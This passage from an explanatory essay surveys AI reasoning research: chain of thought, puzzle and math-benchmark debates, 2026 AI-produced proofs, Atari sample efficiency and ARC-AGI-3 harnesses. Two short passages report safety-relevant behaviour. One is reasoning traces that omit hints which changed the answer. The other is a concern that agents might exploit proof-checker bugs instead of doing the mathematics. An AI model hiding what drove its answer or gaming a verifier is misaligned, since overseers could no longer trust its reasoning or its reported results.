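Writing out steps helps transformers, the type of network behind most language models, partly for a mathematical reason. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, under standard assumptions about computation, a transformer that must answer immediately cannot solve some simple problems once the input is long enough. For example, it cannot keep track of five cups through a long series of swaps. It can if it writes a step after each swap, because each written step gives it another pass through its layers.

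More time also allows more attempts. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success and the model can recognise success, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. A model that can't recognise success can still give the answer it reaches most often. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers.

Yann LeCun, Bengio's co-author, has long objected that errors accumulate. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 100 steps comes out right only 37% of the time. This assumes that the model never corrects an error. If it goes back and corrects nine errors in ten, the figure rises to 90%. The backtracking that appeared during DeepSeek's training is therefore a large part of why long reasoning works.

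The written steps are not a complete record of what the network computes. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions they gave its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor. Similarly, according to Bengio and colleagues, people who practice a skill stop needing the conscious attention it once took.

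### School problems with new numbers

Some people still doubted that higher scores meant the models were reasoning. GSM8K had been public since 2021, so its questions could have been in the training data. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the test, which they gave to more than 20 models.

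Someone who understands a word problem should do about as well when its numbers change. Most of the models scored lower on the new versions of the test than on the original, and one small model's highest and lowest scores across the versions were about 15 points apart.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added remarks to the problems that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini by 65.7 percentage points and that of an early version of o1 by 17.5. The researchers concluded that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

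Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that much of the variation in scores between versions of the test could be due to chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of four points. Over 50 such tests, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. They also noted that the new numbers tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. GPT-4o, the strongest ordinary model in the study, lost almost no accuracy when the numbers changed.

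The irrelevant remarks are better evidence, though the study did not test people for comparison. Some readers would also wonder why a maths problem includes a remark about small kiwis.

The first finding no longer holds for later models. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers, where memorized templates for school problems would be of little use. It is less clear whether the second finding still holds. Planted distractions already lowered o1's accuracy much less than Phi-3-mini's, but advanced mathematics problems seldom contain them, so a high score on such problems is only indirect evidence that a model can ignore distractions.

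### Puzzles of increasing size

Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple next tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could control, and reported the results in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. Models had to list every move, and an attempt failed if any move was wrong.

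"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, giving each 25 attempts at puzzles of each size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, neither kind solved any. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

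Performance also depended on the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the training data contained few examples of the river puzzle. If so, the difference is what one would expect from a system that relies on familiar patterns.

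Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Claude as a named co-author. The reply made several points:

- **Output limits.** Long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi do not fit in the allowance of 64,000 tokens, and some models wrote that they were stopping for that reason.
- **Impossible puzzles.** The river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, but the study had counted these cases as failures.
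- **A different answer format.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, models wrote one that worked.

The second point is correct, but the first is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, 15 discs would need some 330,000 tokens, but ten discs need only about 10,000, and the models already failed at ten. Lawsen later described the reply as partly a joke that contained mistakes. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests and got results that partly supported both sides. Models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when allowed to solve the puzzle a few moves at a time. But they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable ones.

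Strict scoring of long answers explains some of the collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right will complete 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time. A person with pencil and paper might not do better, but someone who knows the method can usually notice and correct a mistake, which these models often failed to do.

By November 2025 a system built around a language model had passed this limit. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, along with the method to follow, and accepted an answer only when it led a vote by a large enough margin. So the collapse was not a limit on what people can build from such networks. But the researchers had supplied the algorithm and divided the task into steps, and the original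 study was meant to test whether the models could do both themselves.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Another doubt is that reinforcement learning may only make a model find its existing good answers more reliably, since the model can only earn a reward for an answer it already sometimes produces. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by comparing pretrained models with the same models after reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

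The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and usually passed them when given dozens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

Two imaginary problems show how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero, because successes on it were too rare for training to reinforce. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one never solves the second.

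Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' solutions were already fairly probable outputs of the pretrained models. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions, however, did extend the range of problems it could solve. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, gives odder evidence for the same view. Rewarding attempts at random raised one model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Other families of models gained little from random rewards, so the first model's gain must have depended heavily on its pretraining.

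Two groups replied with experiments. Xumeng Wen and colleagues at Microsoft pointed out that a pretrained model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. When they required the reasoning steps to be right as well, the trained models kept their lead. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, more than 2,000 training steps, on a wide mix of tasks. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

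Nobody outside the companies can repeat Yue's comparison on the leading models of 2026, because the companies do not release the pretrained versions. The finding is still fairly accurate for short training runs in early 2025, but it is much less convincing as a claim about the limits of the method, because models trained this way have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before. The pretrained network gave those proofs some tiny probability, as it does every possible text, but a network that would need longer than the age of the universe to produce a proof by sampling cannot prove the theorem in any useful sense.

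### The mathematics of 2026

Like Go, mathematics can provide a clear score, because a program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

The first famous result came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for large n, no arrangement has essentially more such pairs than a suitably scaled grid. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

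In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Mathematicians had not known for some 90 years whether this was possible. The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

OpenAI first ran this search with 1,000 agents for 50 hours on a simplified problem, then with about 10,000 agents on the full equations, for a total of 88 hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *陶哲轩、邓煜等菲尔兹奖得主“开炮”* (2026). Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that formal verification took another 17 hours.

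How much of the idea came from people is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies seeing that work, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a breakdown without any outside force, also reached with extensive help from AI.

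Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of computation. Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a well-known shortcut for computing the determinant of a larger table, but computing the permanent of a 20 by 20 table directly means adding 20! products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of operations that stays within a fixed power of the table's size. Such a proof must rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so testing individual methods isn't enough.

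The best-known result is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. It implies that the error in a simple estimate of the number of primes up to x grows hardly faster than the square root of x. Up to one million, for example, there are 78,498 primes, and the estimate is about 130 too high. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting for a real attempt. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

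He gives one example from the proof, which derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a related problem with polynomials. Stepanov's argument depends on how many times a root repeats, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Claude suggested imitating one with a chain of theta lifts, a known method for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

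The four results followed a broader improvement in the models' abilities. Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. So many results make it hard to argue that the models happened upon a few easy cases.

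### Checking a proof of 17 million lines

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Nobody could read it in a day, but it took volunteers only about a day to confirm that it was right. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
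2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two separate tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib.
4. Every step is valid. Several independent programs checked the raw proof.

A mistake in the first or third item would have meant that the proof was valid but proved the wrong theorem. The fourth depends on the checking programs, which can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless asked to. He wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers ran it and the other checkers on an exported copy of the proof, which hidden code could not tamper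 with.

Reliable checking also explains how systems that often make mistakes can produce results that are certain to be correct. Thousands of agents can follow bad ideas as long as the checker rejects them. The models still have to find the proof, and there are too many possible proofs for blind search to work, so they must be proposing good steps far more often than chance, much as AlphaGo's policy network proposed good moves. These systems reason, by any definition based on what a system can do. They carry out long sequences of deliberate steps, in combinations that the training data did not contain, which is what Bengio's system 2 was meant to cover.

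### Proof and understanding

On September 11, before the last two of these results, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presented a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, and others then spent years simplifying those ideas until students could learn them. If companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, mathematics may gain many true statements but few new ideas.

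Gowers (2026), for example, recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but he noticed a pattern in the cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and those always differ by 6. In general, taking differences of nth powers n times gives n factorial. If a machine had given him a proof of the theorem, he would have missed this discovery.

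Other mathematicians disputed the declaration in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that no single person has fully absorbed the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof thousands of pages long. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the point, but observes that universities have rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He finds it odd to blame machines for becoming good at what universities chose to reward.

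The medallists make a strong point about what solutions are worth to mathematics, but it doesn't show that the machines fail to reason, because a proof can be valid and original without teaching anybody anything. It leaves open whether the systems understand what they prove, meaning that they know which ideas matter and can convey them. The evidence on that question is mixed. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A mathematician who could explain a theorem only at that length would not seem to have grasped it.

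An expert found the short suggestion about the chain of theta lifts illuminating, and the same method also settled the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions. In late November, Williams judged the proof too long and too rough for anyone to say how much new mathematics it contained. Alpöge expects others to simplify it a great deal. If models can do that, it will be harder to distinguish solving a problem from understanding it.

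Williams also raises the possibility that the ability will not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. The use of verifiable rewards gives some reason to take this seriously, since no program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a proof, either to train a model or to reject its mistakes.

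## Learning an unfamiliar task from little experience

The models that proved theorems in 2026 had trained on a vast amount of mathematics. People can also become good at something they have never seen before, sometimes within minutes. In 2016, when deep learning had just mastered Go, cognitive scientists used an old video game to show how far neural networks were from doing this.

### 924 hours of Frostbite

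In Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a block to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. Once the igloo is complete, the player has to reach it before time runs out. Along the way, the player can collect fish and has to avoid bears, geese and cold water.

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned 49 Atari games in 2015 from the pixels on the screen and the score. On 29 of them it did as well as a professional games tester, or better. For each possible joystick move, the network estimates the total points still to come, with later points counting slightly less. Training moves each estimate towards a target such as

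points just earned + 0.99 × (highest estimate on the next screen)

Suppose a jump earns 10 points and the highest estimate on the next screen is 200. The target is 208, so if the network had estimated 180 for the jump, training moves that estimate up toward 208. This method needs no model of the game, but it is slow because the value of a finished igloo spreads back to the jumps that began it only through many small corrections.

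*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared DQN with the tester on Frostbite. DQN had played for about 924 hours and the tester for about two, yet DQN reached less than 10% of the tester's performance. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96%, but they also needed a lot of practice. After two hours, one of them was below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and after 231 hours it was at 46%.

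Two of the researchers then tried the game themselves, after each had watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. After five minutes of practice they scored 3,520 and 4,060 points, close to the tester's average of 4,335, and within 20 minutes they had scored 7,810 and 6,710. The difference between 20 minutes and hundreds of hours is so large that it doesn't matter that this was a weak experiment, with only two people, who had a point to make, playing single games.

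Lake and colleagues think people learn so fast because they build a model of the game's objects, causes and purpose. Such a model also lets people change their goal. Somebody who understands Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, to touch every floe exactly once, or to beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. DQN had learned only which moves lead to points, so each new goal would have required more training.

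A reviewer of the paper objected that the tester, unlike the network, brought years of relevant experience to the game. The objection is serious, because a 20-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours, and the network's 924 hours of play are less than 1% of that. Lake and colleagues accept the point, but reply that people never learn anything from scratch, so AI researchers should find out how to bring earlier knowledge to new tasks. They leave open whether engineers should build that knowledge in or let the system learn it.

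### Atari in two hours

Later researchers tried to make Atari agents learn from less experience. Their usual test, Atari 100K, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. That is about two hours of play per game, as much practice as the human tester had.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent whose average score beat the tester's under this limit. Like MuZero, it searches using a learned model of the game. It also learns to predict its own internal description of the next screen. That description consists of hundreds of numbers, whereas a reward is only one, so EfficientZero can learn more from each screen. Without this extra training, its average score fell from 1.94 times the tester's to 0.88 times.

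BBF, the agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), did about as well without search. It updates its network eight times after every action, whereas DQN updated its network once every four actions. BBF also resets part of the network at intervals, which keeps it from fitting its early experience too closely.

These averages hide large differences between games. Researchers convert each score to a scale on which random play is 0 and the tester is 1. In Breakout, BBF scored 371 and the tester scored 30, which puts BBF at 12.8 on this scale. In Private Eye, where points are hard to find, BBF scored 41 and the tester scored 69,571, which puts BBF at 0.0002. The average of these two results is more than six times human level, although BBF learned almost nothing about Private Eye. Across all 26 games, BBF beat the tester in 12 and EfficientZero in 14.

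Frostbite is among the games where the human tester still leads. DreamerV3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), came closest to the tester's score. It practises inside a learned model of the game. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) describes a newer agent that also learns a model and has a higher average over the 26 games, but it did much worse on Frostbite. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combines five BBF networks into an agent called MeanQ-BBF.

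| Player | Frostbite score after about two hours of practice |
|---|---|
| Random play (no practice) | 65 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 296 |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 722 |
| MeanQ-BBF (2026) | 1,955 |
| BBF (2023) | 2,385 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 3,377 |
| Professional tester | 4,335 |

Scores on this game vary a lot between training runs, so the ranking of the agents is not very reliable. BBF did far better in two hours than DQN had in 924, but after ten years of work, agents of this type still show the gap that Lake and colleagues described. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) beats the human benchmark in all 57 standard Atari games, but it needs up to 390 million frames per game, or about 1,800 hours.

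All these agents begin each game knowing nothing about ice, bears or igloos. Models trained on text and images do know about them, but they don't easily turn that knowledge into skill at a fast game. *AtariBench* (2026) compared such models with agents each trained on a single game, and the specialised agents came first in 14 of 16 games. Those agents had practised for a long time, so the comparison tested skill and gives little evidence about speed of learning.

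### Chollet's definition of intelligence

When learners differ this much in knowledge and practice, their final scores don't reveal which of them learns better. This is the reasoning behind the definition that ARC Prize uses, which comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In outline, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is the average of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

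Generalising is harder the more the test differs from what practice has already covered.

Developers can get a high score by giving a system unlimited practice or by writing the solution into it, and both increase the denominator of the formula. AlphaGo Zero needed 29 million games to reach its full strength. By this definition, a beginner who plays decently after 50 games may be the more intelligent learner.

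The formula's terms are hard to measure, especially for a language model trained on much of the internet. Chollet's practical solution was a test whose tasks need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. They know that objects hold together and don't vanish, that some things act on purpose, that small numbers can be added and compared, and that shapes can be inside or next to one another. The test avoids words, arrows and anything else that people learn later.

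He uses human intelligence as the standard but doesn't think it is universal. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb, presumably because evolution never prepared them for it.

### One puzzle and three versions of the test

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few examples, typically three, of a coloured grid before and after a change. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

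In one puzzle, each grid is four squares by four, and some squares start black and must be coloured blue, red, green or yellow. In the examples, each finished grid has every colour once in each row and column, as in a small sudoku. If a row of the new grid has blue, red and green, its black square must therefore become yellow. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning to solve this puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

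No two puzzles have the same rule, so memorising old solutions should not help. ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the three existing versions of the test.

| Version | What the solver has to do | How people did |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 30 seconds per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Find several rules that work together | About five minutes per puzzle |
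| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn to play a new game without instructions | A median of about seven minutes per attempt |

The third version is closest to the Frostbite comparison. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player isn't told the controls or the aim. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Unlike Atari games, these games change only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

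ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that most people could complete every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

A score depends on action efficiency, meaning how few actions a player needs the first time it meets a level. The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. The score for the level is

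(human baseline / player's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. At that point the test stops the model, so anything slower gets nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, completing only the first three is worth at most 40%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

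### From under 1% to 100%

A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first ARC competition in 2020 with a score of about 20%. Language models that answered immediately did badly for years, even as they grew much larger. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

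Some of this progress may come from the kind of practice that Chollet wanted to exclude. ARC's data files represent colours by numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize mentioned neither the test nor this code when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, but the model's reasoning used the right numbers for the colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had seen plenty of ARC data in training. A company can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. Chollet and colleagues can't say how much such training raised the scores, or whether anyone did it deliberately.

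On the third version, no leading model reached 1% at its launch.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that keeps its reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

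By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had also scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that a test like Chollet's may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The scores of weaker models support this. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 96.5% on the grid puzzles of the first version and 81.7% on those of the second, but only 2.55% on the games of the third. If the puzzles had measured a general ability to handle new problems, the model should have done better on the games.

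### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often described correctly what a key did but failed to work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it.

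The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as a version of Breakout. Lake and colleagues wanted machines to use prior knowledge, but here it made the models waste actions on rules from the wrong game.

Success could be misleading too. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Acting on this belief happened to work on that easy level, but the second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets.

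These failures fit the critics' distinction between finding patterns and building a model of a situation. But ARC Prize also tested the models under a considerable handicap.

### The two harnesses

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, in which the model receives the new screen after each move and chooses its next action. In OpenAI's account of the July tests, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square, about 42 screens would fill the record.

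GPT-5.6 therefore had to work out the game again at each move, and gradually lost the evidence it needed to do so. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that its own products use. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material when the record grew too long. GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize later added a second harness with these features, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with reasoning effort set to maximum, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% came from a lower setting. Remembering its earlier work helped Astra much more than thinking harder about each move. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, compared with 35.2% in the standard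 harness.

The rise from 7.8% in July to 99.9% in September therefore came from both a better model and a better harness. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two months.

ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and it wants an interface that treats all companies alike. But the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people play. A human tester who forgot every thought after each key press, and could read only a few notes, would also do badly. The Provider Adapter also contains no hints about the games. Some other harnesses contain strategies that people wrote after seeing public games, and their effects vary widely between games. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

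### Fewer actions than people

In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models that understand a game tend to play it about as efficiently as people do, and the rest make no progress. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even once they could finish the games.

The comparison favours Astra in one respect. ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each game they completed, with no bonus for using few actions. Trying a key takes a person less effort than working out what it will do, whereas a model can write thousands of tokens before each move.

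Counting actions also leaves out Astra's training, which is part of the experience in Chollet's formula. Outsiders cannot tell whether that training included large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize makes its private games different from the public ones to reduce this problem, but it cannot inspect the training data. The result does show that a trained model can learn the rules and aim of a game it has not seen before, in about as many moves as a person needs. Neither DQN nor the models of March 2026 could do this.

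### Astra's notes and Marcus's claim

In the standard harness, Astra chose which notes to keep and invented a compact notation for them. In a game with coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, it wrote the three-step plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes recorded which square operated which control, or the player's position and direction.

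ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. A fourth compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. Together, these programs are a model of the game in the critics' sense, because they can predict the results of moves that nobody has made yet.

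Marcus recommended combining deep learning with symbolic AI in 2018. In his reaction to Astra, he finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models (quoted by gleem in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*). Earlier in 2026, in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he had argued that pure language models would not reach AGI without symbolic methods, and that AI companies were quietly adopting such methods.

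He is right that symbols helped. In the standard harness, the notes were the main thing Astra could carry from one move to the next, so they must account for much of its 62.7%. A program that predicts patrols is symbolic by any definition.

But two things weaken the claim. First, Astra produced the notation and the programs itself, as the output of a trained network. They are evidence that reasoning benefits from symbols, but also that a network can learn to use symbols without engineers building in a separate symbolic system. Second, Astra's best results came from the Provider Adapter, which retains reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that reasoning looks like algebra, ordinary English or neither.

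### What small systems can do

ARC Prize also runs an annual competition for programs that work offline on limited hardware. These programs are far less accurate than the leading models, but they show more clearly how much experience a puzzle requires.

NVARC, a team at Nvidia, won in 2025 with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Its network has 4 billion weights and was first trained on artificial puzzles. Before answering each new puzzle, it trains further on that puzzle's examples, a method called test-time training. CompressARC, another entry, has only 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Gradient descent can therefore find some rules from a handful of examples without earlier experience, although the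 programmers built in some knowledge about grids.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a system that searches for a short program to turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, without using a neural network. The preference for short programs matters because a long one could simply list the answers to the examples. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's network, the combined system scored 31.53% in the competition.

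This supports Marcus's recommendation more directly than Astra's notes do, because the symbolic part really is separate and the combination beat both of its parts. However, models without such a part score above 90% on the same version of the test, but with much more knowledge and computing power. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Under Chollet's definition, a program like AlexNot could in principle be more intelligent than a model that solves seven times as many puzzles.

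### The limits of the games

Astra's run at 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses, mostly for their time. The energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game at household electricity prices. These figures leave out the cost of raising and educating the tester and of training Astra.

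ARC Prize does not take Astra's result as proof of AGI, partly because the games are small and closed. Their rules are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each level has a fixed goal, though the player has to discover it. People who start a new job or move to a new country have to learn from results that depend partly on chance, and often nobody can tell them what would count as success. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

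## Autonomy: finishing long tasks without help

A person takes about seven minutes to attempt one of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Most paid work consists of longer tasks, and the critics of 2016 had reason to doubt that neural networks could manage them. Rohrer had pointed out that networks played Atari games very badly when a game required a series of actions.

Autonomy here means carrying a given goal through many steps without help, including noticing and recovering from errors. Choosing the goal is a separate ability, one that running a business requires.

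### How an agent works through a task

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges a cent too much. The agent works in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the request, with a description of the tools it can use, such as reading a file or running a program.
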